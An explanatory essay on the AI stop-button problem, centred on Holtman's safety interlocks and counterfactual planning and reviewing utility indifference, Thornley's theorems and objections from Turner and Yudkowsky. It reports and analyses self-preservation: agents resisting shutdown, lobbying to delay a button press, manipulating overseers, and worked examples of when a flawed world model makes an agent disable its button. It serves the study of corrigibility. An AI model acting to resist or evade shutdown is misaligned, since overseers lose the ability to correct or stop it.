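# Koen Holtman's safety interlocks as an answer to the stop-button problem

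## The stop-button problem and what Holtman set out to do

The stop-button problem, or shutdown problem, is how to build a capable AI agent that neither prevents people from stopping it nor causes the stop itself. An agent here is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Koen Holtman, a researcher in Eindhoven, published one answer in 2021. His agent has three safety interlocks, which are mechanisms that stop a machine under set conditions. The interlocks are an emergency button, a time limit, and a limit on the agent's own projected power. The agent plans using a deliberately false model of the world in which none of the three has any effect. Holtman had artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, meaning systems that match or exceed people at general problem solving.

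### Why an agent would resist

Weak systems pose no such problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has no information about its operators' power to switch it off and no means of interfering with them. The argument that a stronger agent would resist has four premises:

1. The agent has a goal that gives every course of events a score, and it tries to make the score as high as possible.
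2. A stopped agent earns nothing more, so a stop lowers the score.
3. The agent's model of the world is good enough to predict the stop, its cost, and which actions would make it less likely.
4. Of all the plans open to it, the agent carries out the one with the highest predicted score.

The agent will keep people away from the button whenever it can gain more by doing so than it loses. It does not need a survival instinct to do this. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine whose only task is to fetch coffee. The machine cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, so disabling its off-switch becomes part of the task.

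*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) turns the argument into a simulation. An agent runs a car factory and scores 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. The people around it are turning against petrol cars, and after the agent's sixth step they will press a button that changes the score for a petrol car to −2. In each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later press. Once somebody presses the button, the agent always switches to electric cars. Leaving the button alone is a separate property, and it is harder to achieve. The agent lobbies whenever lobbying has any effect, and when one round of lobbying delays the press by two steps, nobody presses the button during the factory's 25-step life.

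Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how widely the second premise applies. An agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, so a stop that hurts one goal need not make the overall outcome worse by the agent's own standards. That is right, but it leaves open how common agents that resist being stopped will be.

Experiments on language models have not settled the question. Thorstad reviews a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A DeepMind team then eliminated the behaviour in three leading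 models by explaining how to comply. The tests used 2025 models on one harmless task, and the results may reflect unclear instructions as much as any pursuit of a goal.

### The 2015 requirements

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave the problem the form that most later work uses. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such an agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself, and builds new agents only if they are corrigible too. Thornley calls an agent "shutdownable" if it shuts down when people want it to, which is a narrower property.

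The stop button served Soares and colleagues as a small model of this wider property. They set five requirements for the agent's utility function U, the rule that assigns a number to each outcome:

1. U must give the agent reason to shut down when somebody presses the button.
2. U must not give it reason to prevent the press.
3. U must not give it reason to press the button itself or otherwise cause the press.
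4. U must give it reason to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent should pursue its normal goal, U_N.

Keeping the button in repair belongs to the wider definition and is missing from the five, an omission that matters for any real device.

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to resist being stopped, and they rejected two shortcuts. The first was to penalize the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button. The agent would still have its original incentive to resist, so it would have reason to look for forms of manipulation that the penalty's wording didn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The second was to make the agent uncertain about its goal. Such an agent, if told to find out what satisfies people internally, might try giving them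 opiates and stimulants, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it.

### Utility indifference

Their main candidate came from Armstrong, one of the paper's authors. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would try to take control of the detonator or the guard. To prevent this, he proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

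Suppose the agent follows U_N while the button is up and switches to a second function, U_S, which rewards shutting down, once the button is down. If shutting down scores less than carrying on, the agent will spend resources to keep the button up. If it scores more, the agent will spend resources to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening its programmers into pressing it. Only a narrow range of scores avoids both problems. In one set of runs of Holtman's car factory, lobbying stops when an electric car built after the press scores exactly 2. At 1.5 the agent lobbies for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press. A balance set at the start won't last, because the value of carrying on changes with the agent's circumstances.

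Utility indifference therefore adds a correction, f, that depends on the action *a* the agent has just taken:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

E is the agent's expected value. The first part of f adds the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so both branches have the same expected value. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down after the button is pressed, and that beforehand it will not give up any amount of U_N just to change the probability of a press.

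"Corrigibility" also proves that utility indifference fails. Until the stop button is pressed, the agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser that believes the button will never be pressed. If it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, it will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines obey the button, which breaks the fourth requirement.

The other failure, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news, breaks the third requirement. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay up only on heads, so the expected value given no press would be 10, and f gives the branch with the press the same value. The agent therefore builds the arm, because doing so raises its expected value from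 5 to 10.

They thought some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix this second failure but left the idea to future work. Holtman's 2021 design pursued that idea. They thought the first failure looked harder to fix. They also said that "shut down" has no clear meaning for an agent halfway through constructing a building, and called the field wide open.

### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues had reasoned about agents that maximise a utility function. Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, proved three theorems about a broader class of agents, whose beliefs and preferences meet certain mostly mild conditions.

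The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press, or try to cause it, where the choice affects only the probability of a press. If the agent prefers what follows when the button stays up, it will try to prevent the press. If it prefers what follows a press, it will try to cause one. The conditions are these:

- The agent thinks at least one step ahead.
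- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Its ranking of two options does not depend on what else is on offer.
- Moving probability between prospects it regards as equally good makes no difference to it.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

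An agent with no preference either way would avoid this problem, but the second theorem shows why a useful agent will seldom be in that position. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, don't depend on what other options are available, and are complete, meaning that of any two prospects the agent either prefers one or values both exactly equally. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover from zero to five of them in either a short life or a long one. Within each length, it prefers more facts to fewer. It can then be neutral about at most six of the 36 pairings of a short life with a long one. In at least 30 pairings, it has a reason to want the button up or down.

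The time and effort that tampering takes will not always deter a patient agent. By the third theorem, an agent patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later will in some cases also give up something now to control the button later. The theorem again assumes completeness, transitivity and independence from the other options, and also that the agent is indifferent between histories with the same score at every step and the same moment of shutdown. For example, an agent that would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first will give up those 50 to prevent a shutdown at the second step. A less patient agent will give up less to control the button, but impatient agents are of little use.

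This proves only that an agent which reliably leaves its button alone must break at least one condition, so a solution may still be possible. Thornley examined each condition and found none that a useful agent could clearly learn to break with the desired result. Utility indifference breaks the condition of independence from the other options, and Thornley thinks it has some promise despite the defects found in 2015. A design can also avoid Thornley's setting, in which the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs and the agent believes that pressing the button shuts it down. An agent that plans with a model in which the button does nothing does not plan with that belief.

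### Replies and newer results

Thorstad accepts the first theorem but questions its relevance. A dog that prefers eating something foul to leaving it may still drop it on command, because the command changes what the dog prefers. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about people's wishes may then prefer to stop. Such an agent would also care whether it had tampered with the button after a request, contrary to one of Thornley's conditions.

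Thornley had considered training an agent to dislike tampering but doubted that anyone could confirm the training had worked. There are too many ways to tamper, including decoy buttons, threats, and copies without a button, and a strong enough temptation might outweigh the dislike. Thorstad's reply holds for an agent that gives real weight to what people want, but a stop button matters most when an agent fails to do so.

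Other recent work accepts the difficulty and gives up the ordinary single scale of value. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the negative result by showing that no single reward signal can satisfy all five of the 2015 requirements across a broad class of environments if the agent simply maximises the signal's expected discounted sum. The paper instead uses several separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) also give up the single scale in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*.

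Thornley's later proposal drops completeness, so the agent has preferences only between histories of equal length. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues have trained agents of this kind to collect coins in small grid worlds. Thorstad objects that such an agent picks at random between a short run and a long one, however many more coins the long one offers. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the approach falls short of corrigibility because the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Conitzer instead explores making shutdown the agent's primary goal, but concedes that the argument for doing so is far from conclusive.

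### Holtman's papers

Holtman started from utility indifference. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, first released in 2019, adds a safety layer to an agent's utility function, with a balancing term that the agent computes when somebody presses the button. Holtman states that the resulting agent meets all five of the 2015 requirements and a sixth that Holtman added. Holtman also proves that the layer works in "non-hostile universes", which contain no force strong enough to break the safety features. In the revised version of April 2020, Holtman warns, based on follow-up work, that an agent can provably meet all these requirements and still be less corrigible than one would like.

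Holtman's July 2020 paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, replaces the button with an input terminal. People can use it to give the agent a new reward function, the rule that scores each step, or to make the agent switch itself off. When a new function arrives, the balancing term gives the agent a reward equal to the value it expected under the old function minus the value it expects under the new one. In the car factory simulation, the agent with this term never lobbied at any of the eight levels of lobbying power Holtman tested. Holtman claims only that the layer suppresses the incentive to manipulate people "partially, and sometimes fully". The dangers he says remain include an agent that dismantles the terminal for spare parts and one that builds sub-agents without a stop button.

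The 2020 agent plans as if its reward function will never change. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) moves that false assumption out of the reward function and into the agent's model of the world, where a reader can see it in a diagram. One agent in this January 2021 paper behaves exactly like the 2020 agent with the balancing term. Holtman argues that the new method makes plain what previously took dense proofs to show. On 2 February, Holtman followed the paper with *Counterfactual Planning* (Holtman, 2021), a series of five posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research. The third post, "Creating AGI Safety Interlocks", presents the three interlocks.

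Holtman writes in that post that the design does not fully solve the stop-button problem. It suppresses what Holtman calls the direct incentive, the agent's reason to control the button because a stop would reduce its reward. Indirect incentives to control the button, which arise in other ways, may remain, and Holtman cites them as the reason for adding the time limit and the power limit. In the January paper, Holtman writes that many techniques can lower the risk that the agent removes or damages its interlocks, but none can provably bring it to zero. Holtman concludes that how much risk to accept, given the system's benefits, is a policy decision, and that engineers should give any potentially powerful agent several independent safety mechanisms so that they are unlikely to all fail at once.

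## How the three interlocks work

Holtman's SI (safety interlock) agent combines an ordinary planning agent with a switch that can override it. Holtman defines the SI agent with two diagrams, one for the world it acts in and one for the model it plans in, and a rule that connects them.

### The learning world

The learning world is the world in which the agent acts and gathers observations. For a deployed agent, it is the real world. The agent's compute core is the hardware and software that turn sensor input into actions. The agent's surroundings include its sensors, its motors and the stop button. At each time step, the surroundings are in some state, s, and the compute core sends out an action, a. A function S then gives the probability of each possible next state.

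After every step, the agent adds the old state, the action and the new state to its observation record, which may start empty or already hold entries from earlier training. A learning system uses this record to build L, a prediction of S. Learning is perfect if L comes to equal S, which Holtman considers generally impossible in complex real environments. Reasonable learning requires only that L approximate S well enough. The standard depends on the application, and might be a minimum score on a benchmark that compares L with S.

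The SI agent's learning world also contains a mode, which is either "go" or "stop". The interlocks work by changing this mode.

### The planning world

The planning world is a model inside the compute core. It starts from the current state, L predicts what each action leads to, and the reward function R scores each step. The agent looks for the best policy, meaning the rule for choosing actions that gives the highest expected total reward:

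U_p = E[R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + …]

Here E is the expected value, R_0 is the reward for the current step and R_1 is the reward for the next. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. At every step, the agent builds a new planning world from the latest state and L.

Programmers specify by hand which parts the planning world has and which parts affect which others. The agent learns only how the surroundings respond to actions. The programmers can therefore leave the mode out without searching a learned model for whatever represents "I get switched off".

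An agent that uses this planning world in a learning world without interlocks is a factual planner, because its model is meant to match reality. Holtman adds the interlocks to the learning world but leaves the planning world unchanged, which makes the same model counterfactual, or deliberately false. *Graphical World Models, Counterfactuals, and Machine Learning Agents* (Holtman, 2021), the second post in the Alignment Forum series, introduces counterfactual worlds with a game of two dice. Changing the red die to have a six on every side creates a counterfactual version of the game.

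### The stop rule

In go mode, the SI agent takes the action that is best in its planning world. In stop mode, it does nothing. The mode is "stop" if at least one of these conditions holds, and "go" otherwise:

1. The mode was already "stop".
2. Somebody has pressed the emergency button.
3. The number of time steps, t, is greater than the limit T_max.
4. The agent's projected power, U_p, is greater than the limit U_max.

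The first condition makes every stop permanent, so the agent stays stopped even if someone releases the button or U_p later falls. The time limit is there in case the people overseeing the agent can no longer act, and the power limit is there in case they cannot act fast enough.

Holtman notes that in a more advanced design, the agent could follow a prepared shutdown policy instead of doing nothing. This would partly answer Soares and colleagues' worry about stopping an agent halfway through constructing a building. People would have to write that policy, because the agent makes no plans for being stopped.

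Holtman's wording leaves some doubt about whether a stop takes effect immediately or one step later. In one passage, the agent does nothing "for all subsequent time steps" after an interlock triggers. In another, the power limit stops the agent before it takes the first step of a dangerous plan, which is possible only if the mode changes before the agent acts. The difference is one action, which could matter if that action begins a dangerous plan.

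### A worked example

The following example does not come from Holtman. An agent makes 10 paperclips per step in a job that lasts 10 steps. It earns a reward of 1 per paperclip, without discounting. People will press the stop button after step 2, and the stop takes effect at once. The agent can disable the button first, but doing so uses up one step.

| Plan | Factual planner's forecast | SI agent's forecast | Real outcome |
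|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Disable the button | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The factual planner scores 20 if it leaves the button alone and 90 if it disables it, so it disables the button. The SI agent's planning world also contains the press after step 2, but in that world the agent keeps working after the press. Leaving the button alone therefore scores 100 and disabling it scores 90, so the agent leaves it alone. At step 2, with nine steps left, the scores are 90 and 80, and the agent makes the same choice. Then people press the real button, and the agent stops with 20 paperclips.

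The argument that a capable agent would resist being stopped has four premises, and the design removes only the third, which concerns what the agent can predict. The agent's model may correctly predict that the button will be pressed and which actions would prevent this, but it does not predict that the press will stop the agent or what the agent will lose as a result.

For the same reason, the agent gains nothing by causing a press, so it would not build the button-pressing arm that defeated utility indifference. In its planning world a press changes nothing, so the coin toss is worth the same with or without the arm, and building the arm would be wasted effort.

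The false model also makes the agent less useful. Suppose the paperclip agent could spend its first three steps building a machine that doubles its output. In the planning world, this plan yields seven steps of 20 paperclips, or 140 in total, compared with 100 without the machine. The agent starts building, people stop it after step 2, and it has made no paperclips. The time limit has a similar effect. Even if the agent could look up T_max, it would still plan as though it would keep running past that point.

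A shorter planning horizon would reduce this waste. Holtman also defines an agent that always plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, and notes that this feature could be combined with the interlocks. With a horizon of three steps, the paperclip agent would expect 30 paperclips if it didn't build the machine and none if it did, so it would not build it. It would also pass up investments that people might want it to make.

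### What the agent knows about the button

Holtman's design allows the SI agent to know where the button is and how it works. Holtman objects to hiding the button because a reasonably curious agent will eventually find out about it, and safety then depends on what the agent does with that knowledge.

The SI agent can correctly predict who will press the button and when. Its planning world leaves out only the effect of the press on the agent's own later actions. *Stop button*, a forum post about a different design, describes an agent that instead evaluates its plans as though a person about to press the button will change their mind.

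All three approaches would lead the paperclip agent to leave its button alone, but they differ when a press has other effects. Suppose the button also cuts power to the agent's motors. The motors are part of the surroundings, so an accurate L predicts that a press will stop them. Leaving the button alone scores 20 in the SI agent's planning world and disabling it scores 90, so the agent disables it. An agent convinced that nobody will press the button would still leave it alone.

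The emergency button must therefore work only by changing the mode inside the compute core. The SI agent has the same reason as any other planner to prevent a pulled plug or a tripped circuit breaker from cutting power to its motors, because that loss of power appears in its planning world.

People's reactions can also give the agent an indirect incentive to prevent the button press, even when L is accurate. In the planning world, people press the button and see the machine carry on. L may predict that they will then try something else, such as breaking the machine. If preventing the press would also prevent that reaction, the agent has an incentive to do so.

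### Indifference and the direct incentive

Holtman calls an agent indifferent to X, a part of the planning world, if replacing the rule that determines X with any other rule leaves U_p unchanged. A diagram with arrows from causes to effects can often show this without any calculation. If the agent's decisions affect X, but no chain of arrows runs from a decision through X to a reward, the agent is indifferent to X.

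Designers can therefore draw a diagram of the planning world, find every chain that runs through the thing the agent should not care about, and cut those chains by deleting or rerouting arrows. They can also delete whole parts of the diagram. Deleting all the rewards would make an agent indifferent to everything, but also useless, so the difficulty is cutting no more than necessary.

The mode is missing from the SI agent's planning world, so no causal chain can run through it. The diagram therefore proves that a press cannot reduce the agent's planned reward by stopping the agent. In Holtman's terms, the agent has no direct incentive to control the button. This does not prove that the agent is indifferent to the button, because the button is still part of the environment's state, and the rewards depend on that state.

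Holtman's input-terminal agent has a stronger guarantee. Its diagram separates the terminal's signal from the rest of the environment, and the agent is indifferent to every future value of that signal.

If learning is perfect, the SI agent's design gives it no direct incentive. Greater intelligence does not change this, because a better planner only finds better ways to raise the same U_p. Errors in L could bring some version of the stop back into the planning world. Even with a perfect L, the agent has no reason to keep the button working, since a working button is worth no more to it than a broken one.

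One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent will notice that the interlocks limit its reward and will remove them. Holtman replies that the objection treats the planner and the machine as a single agent. The reward function R guides choices only in the planning world, where the interlocks have no effect. The machine in the learning world follows the rule for go and stop. Holtman adds that one could define a second reward function that equals 1 whenever the machine does exactly what this rule requires, and 0 otherwise. By that measure, the SI agent behaves perfectly rationally.

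The reply shows that rationality alone does not force the agent to remove its interlocks. It cannot show more than that, because any behaviour is rational under some reward function. It does not establish whether a physical machine will keep following the rule.

Holtman distinguishes a theory from a specification. Suppose somebody playing the dice game throws two ones and scores 12. If the model of the game is a theory, the theory is wrong, but if it is a specification, the player has made a mistake. The design of the SI agent is a specification. As the second post explains, it requires the builders to make sure that the agent's policy stays unmodified, but it does not predict that they will succeed.

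Holtman supports the SI agent with this definition and an argument, but ran no experiment on it. The car factory simulations of 2020 tested other agents. A toy version would not be hard to build. Holtman writes that developers can make such agents by modifying existing systems that learn a model and plan with it, and calls the SI agent "very straightforward" to adapt to systems that learn without one. A toy test could catch mistakes in the definition, but it would reveal little about how well L would predict a world with people in it.

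### The power limit

Machine learning researchers usually treat U_p, the total reward an agent can expect, as a measure of its intelligence. Holtman treats it as a measure of power, following the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In *Power* (1938), Russell defined power as "the production of intended effects" and concluded that it is a quantity. He compared it to energy, which constantly passes from one form into another. He listed wealth, armaments, civil authority and influence on opinion among the forms of power, and warned that studying one form in isolation leads to serious errors.

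An agent might become dangerous through better reasoning, more money or control over other machines, and could turn one of these into another. U_p suits Holtman's purpose because it combines them all into one number, to the extent that they help the agent earn reward.

The limit is meant to guard against an intelligence explosion, in which an agent's abilities grow so rapidly that people could have too little time to press the button. Suppose the paperclip agent has a U_max of 150 and a normal U_p of 100 at the start. If it then finds a way to make 50 paperclips per step, U_p rises to 500 and the agent stops before carrying out the plan. Unlike a factual planner under the same limit, the agent has no reason to keep its forecast low, because its planning world contains no power limit.

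U_p also depends on choices that have nothing to do with power. If the designers award 2 points per paperclip instead of 1, the agent's initial U_p doubles to 200 and the interlock stops it immediately, although its abilities are the same. A bonus of 10 points for every step, whatever the agent does, would have the same result without changing which plan is best. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the U_p of an agent that earns 10 points per step indefinitely from 100 to 1,000.

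Russell thought there was no exact way to compare the power of people who achieve different things. If two artists both want to paint well and become rich, and one only paints well while the other only becomes rich, nobody can work out which has more power. U_p can therefore track one agent over time under one reward function, but it is a poor basis for comparing agents with different goals. If people change an agent's reward function, they must also reconsider U_max.

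U_p is also the agent's own estimate. Holtman notes that real agents usually cannot compute the best policy and must approximate it, so U_p may miss opportunities. Missed opportunities are less dangerous than underestimated consequences, because an agent cannot deliberately use a plan it has not found, and when it does find the plan, U_p rises before the agent acts. But if L predicts that an action will bring a small gain and it actually brings a huge one, the action passes the check.

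In another respect, U_p errs towards caution because it includes rewards from steps the agent will never reach. For example, the paperclip agent expected 100 paperclips but made 20.

Holtman gives no method for choosing U_max. A limit that is too low permanently stops agents that are merely becoming more useful, and one that is too high never triggers.

To make tampering less attractive, Holtman also suggests capping the reward an agent can earn in each step, which makes U_max harder to choose. With a cap of 12, the paperclip agent's U_p could never exceed 120, so a limit of 150 would do nothing. The designers would have to set U_max between the normal 100 and the maximum of 120. Within that narrow range, an agent that had found a modest improvement in production could look the same as one that had gained enormous power and needed only a little of it to reach the cap.

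## Whether the interlocks survive learning

The SI agent has no direct incentive to control its button as long as L, the learned prediction of how the environment responds to actions, is perfect. No agent in a complicated environment will have a perfect L, so the design's value depends on which errors bring the incentive back and how likely they are.

### Finding the off-switch in a learned model

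One reader of Holtman's interlocks post pictured an advanced agent's world model as a vast network of linked concepts, which the agent learns from scratch and keeps revising. The network would include a concept that amounts to "I get turned off". Programmers who knew where it was could block every chain of inference that passes through it, but the reader saw no reliable way to find it. The agent might also reinvent the concept after they deleted it, or have four unconnected versions of it, all of which the programmers would have to find.

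Holtman answered that nobody has to look inside the learned part of the model, because the rule that the agent keeps choosing actions is in the hand-written part of the planning world. Learning supplies only L, which can be a neural network that nobody can interpret. This answers the objection as the reader put it, because the agent cannot reinvent something in a part of the model that learning never changes.

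A related worry remains, because the compute core is a physical object and L may come to describe it along with everything else. Holtman points out that every entry in the observation record also shows what the core did in some state, so a second learning system could use the record to build a self-model, M, that predicts the core's behaviour. None of Holtman's agents uses M to build its planning world. But Holtman's standard of reasonable learning does not prevent a similar model from forming inside L unintentionally, which could happen, for example, if the agent observed its own hardware or read its design documents on the internet.

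Such knowledge is harmless as long as L still predicts the results of whatever action the planner is considering. It becomes a problem if L instead predicts the results of the action the real core would take.

### A model that ignores the proposed action

L takes a state, s, and a proposed action, a, and gives the probability of each possible next state, s′. A faulty version could ignore a, use a self-model to predict what the core would do in state s, and then predict what would follow from that. This version would fit the entire observation record, because the core did take those actions in the past. A lookup table of past steps would fit the record equally well. Holtman treats both as failures of symbol grounding, which here requires the action in the model to stand for the signal that the core actually sends to its motors.

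Reasonable learning excludes both because it requires L to be approximately right for every combination of state and action, even those that have never occurred. Real agents see the world only through sensors, and their internal descriptions of it may look nothing like the world itself. For these agents, Holtman instead requires the sensor readings in the planning world to approximately match those in the learning world, both before an action and one step after it. Engineers can expose the faulty predictor by setting up a state, sending the motors a command that the core would not have chosen, and comparing the result with the prediction.

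Holtman gave two examples of an L contaminated by a self-model:

L(s′, s, a) = S(s′, s, M(s))

L(s′, s, a) = ½ S(s′, s, a) + ½ S(s′, s, M(s))

With the first, the planner's choices have no effect in the planning world, and Holtman expects the agent to freeze up. The second is more dangerous. At each step, the surroundings are equally likely to respond to the planner or to the real core, which obeys the stop button. The planner can still influence events, and it now loses something when the button is pressed.

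With an accurate L, the paperclip agent scored 100 for leaving the button alone and 90 for disabling it. Suppose the self-model correctly predicts that the core will make paperclips until the press after step 2 and then stop for good. With the half-and-half mixture, leaving the button alone scores 60, made up of 20 from the first two steps and an average of 5 from each of the other eight. Trying to disable the button at step 1, and again at step 2 if the first attempt fails, scores 82.5, so the agent tries to disable it.

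Holtman maintains that only specific and large mistakes can restore the direct incentive. One example is an L that wrongly predicts that pressing the button will set off explosives and destroy the paperclip factory. The paperclip arithmetic suggests that the mistake has to be specific but may be quite small. Let w be the weight of the self-model in the mixture, and N the number of working steps that a press would cost. If an attempt to disable the button takes one step and the agent does not discount later rewards, the expected gain from one attempt at step 1 is

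10(1 − w)(Nw − 1) paperclips.

The attempt is worthwhile whenever w is between 1/N and 1. With eight steps at stake, the self-model needs a weight above 1/8, but with 1,000 steps it needs only a weight above 0.1%. Such a model could easily pass a benchmark that checks predictions one step at a time. The standard for a "good enough" L therefore has to become stricter as the agent plans further ahead. A short planning horizon, which Holtman proposes for other reasons, would also help here.

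Holtman considers contamination very unlikely in a high-quality learning system. Many agents sometimes take random actions to learn, which adds actions to the record that no self-model would have predicted. Learning systems also usually prefer the more compact of two predictors that fit the data equally well, and a predictor that models the core as well as its surroundings tends to be less compact.

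However, random exploration doesn't cover what happens after the button is pressed, because a stopped agent takes no actions, including exploratory ones. Except perhaps for the step on which the press occurs, its data will contain no case of an ordinary command sent to the motors with the button pressed. Two explanations of the idle factory then fit the data. Either the core is sending the motors no commands, or a pressed button makes them idle whatever the core sends. An agent that learned the second explanation would have the same reason as a factual planner to disable its button.

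Engineers could close this gap before deployment by holding the button down, driving the motors from separate test equipment, and adding the results to the agent's starting record. Holtman mentions stand-alone equipment of this kind as a way of testing L. It looks essential for states in which somebody has pressed the button, because the agent cannot get the data from its own experience.

### Turner's objections

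Nobody can test every combination of state and action, and some would be disastrous to try. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who has worked on why agents seek power, made a similar point in the discussion that followed Holtman's February 2021 survey of the meanings of corrigibility. Turner was criticising the safety layer in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, but his criticisms are also relevant to the SI agent.

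Turner first argued that an agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 from its off-switch has no obvious way to tell whether people are pressing the button or a rock has fallen on it. If even this simple event is hard to identify in a learned model, proofs about "the button being pressed" may not apply to what people mean by those words. Turner thought Holtman had proved a formal property that might match corrigible behaviour only in certain situations.

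Holtman broadly accepted that description of the proof but saw no problem with the rock pressing the button. Any press stops the agent, whatever caused it. Holtman did not trust a learned classifier to tell people from rocks in every possible emergency, and preferred to accept an occasional accidental stop. This is a good answer for the SI agent, because the stop rule depends on a hardware signal and the planner needs no concept of a press to be unaffected by one. L still has to predict the physical consequences of a press correctly, but that is less demanding than understanding what the people intended.

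The second dispute was about unfamiliar conditions. Holtman had argued that engineers can make even an unreadable model highly reliable by testing it in the conditions where it will work and then keeping those conditions from changing. Turner replied that people might not survive testing an AGI, and asked whether keeping its environment familiar would mean pausing the world forever.

Holtman answered with the example of a paperclip factory whose engineers keep the agent inside and keep intruders and radically new technologies out. They use physical barriers, overseers with a kill switch, automatic interlocks, and penalties in the reward function for leaving the factory. None of these is certain to work, but each lowers the risk. A further worry was that a system might rebuild its whole reasoning apparatus and come to describe the world in new terms. Holtman replied that people who want to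 be safe should not build such a system unless there are massive breakthroughs.

This is ordinary safety engineering, and it suits a machine with a fixed job in a closed building. It suits a general problem-solver less well, since people would want such a system for work nobody has done before. The agent would also change its own environment, so a factory running on methods it invented last week would differ from the one in which the engineers tested L.

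Errors in L also weaken Holtman's case for using several independent safety mechanisms. The agent's lack of interest in the button and the power limit both depend on L, so a single error in L about a plan involving coercion could keep the power limit from triggering and also hide the plan's effect on the button. The time limit and the factory walls do not depend on L, so they are more valuable as backups than their simplicity suggests.

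### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers helped write the 2015 requirements. He doubts that any such design would survive a large increase in capability, and in a 2021 discussion he described corrigibility as contrary to the nature of a system that generates powerful plans. Holtman agreed that corrigibility conflicts with the common picture of AGI as a coherent planner, whose beliefs and choices are all consistent with one another. But he rejected the assumption that every AGI must fit this picture, because people and almost all existing AI systems do not.

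Yudkowsky replied that it is easy to build an AI that believes 2 + 2 = 5 if one gives up the rules of arithmetic, but that the difficulty comes when developers make it stronger. They must train it while it is too weak to harm them, then rely on it in dangerous work where one bad output could kill them before they corrected it. He suspected that as the system grew more intelligent, it would begin to act in important ways as if 2 + 2 = 4. He asked Holtman to say exactly which rule of coherence the design breaks.

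Holtman answered that the agent has an inaccurate model of its own compute core. The correct model, M_c, and the incorrect one, M_i, differ only in whether software in the core obeys the stop signal. The agent plans with M_i but acts in a world that M_c describes correctly. Holtman conceded that such an agent will sometimes act incoherently, but considered this far less dangerous than a general failure of arithmetic because the error is narrow.

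Developers could obtain M_i in two ways. The first is to train the agent in a simulation where the button does nothing, then switch off learning before deployment. Holtman thinks many current systems get their corrigibility this way, but he finds it theoretically unsatisfying and perhaps unsuitable for some kinds of advanced AI. The SI agent uses the second way. It keeps learning L in the real world, and only the hand-written account of the core is false.

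Yudkowsky's objection is strong against the simulated training, because the false belief is in the learned model and further learning in the real world would tend to correct it. The objection is much weaker against the SI agent, whose false belief is in the hand-written part. More data and better learning bring L closer to S, and S describes how the surroundings respond to any command that reaches them, including commands a stopped core would never send. The agent's predictions can therefore become more accurate without correcting the hand-written part. Yudkowsky did not explain how greater intelligence would change that part.

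To approximate the best plan, the builders of a capable agent may train a network to propose promising actions or estimate future reward. If they train it on real events, including real stops, it can learn that pressing the stop button reduces reward. The agent would then no longer choose its actions according to the false planning world. Holtman's definition rules out such a network, but that does not show that an agent without one could match its competitors.

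Holtman also argues in the design's defence that coherence depends on the measure used. An agent that plans perfectly to make paperclips looks incoherent to an observer who scores it on staples. A poker program rewarded for losing is easy to take money from, although it is doing its job well. Holtman applies the same reasoning to the SI agent through R^π, the reward function that gives the agent a point for following its own rule. In a later comment, Holtman asks in what world the consequences should occur if an agent should judge conduct by its consequences.

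None of this answers Yudkowsky's prediction about training. R^π describes whatever the machine is built to do, so it can't show that a training process will produce that machine or preserve its behaviour as it becomes more capable.

Holtman also notes that MIRI showed that one approach to corrigibility had failed but never proved corrigibility impossible. Holtman attributes the failure to the 2015 paper's use of a conditional probability where it needed a counterfactual. In the coin-toss example, learning that the button stayed up implies that the coin landed heads, but imagining that somebody holds the button up implies nothing about the coin. This diagnosis explains why Holtman changes the planning world directly, but it doesn't settle whether people will build powerful AI with a planning world they can change.

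### The fit with present AI systems

Some well-known model-based reinforcement learning systems, which learn how their environment behaves and use what they learn to plan, come close to having the parts Holtman's design needs.

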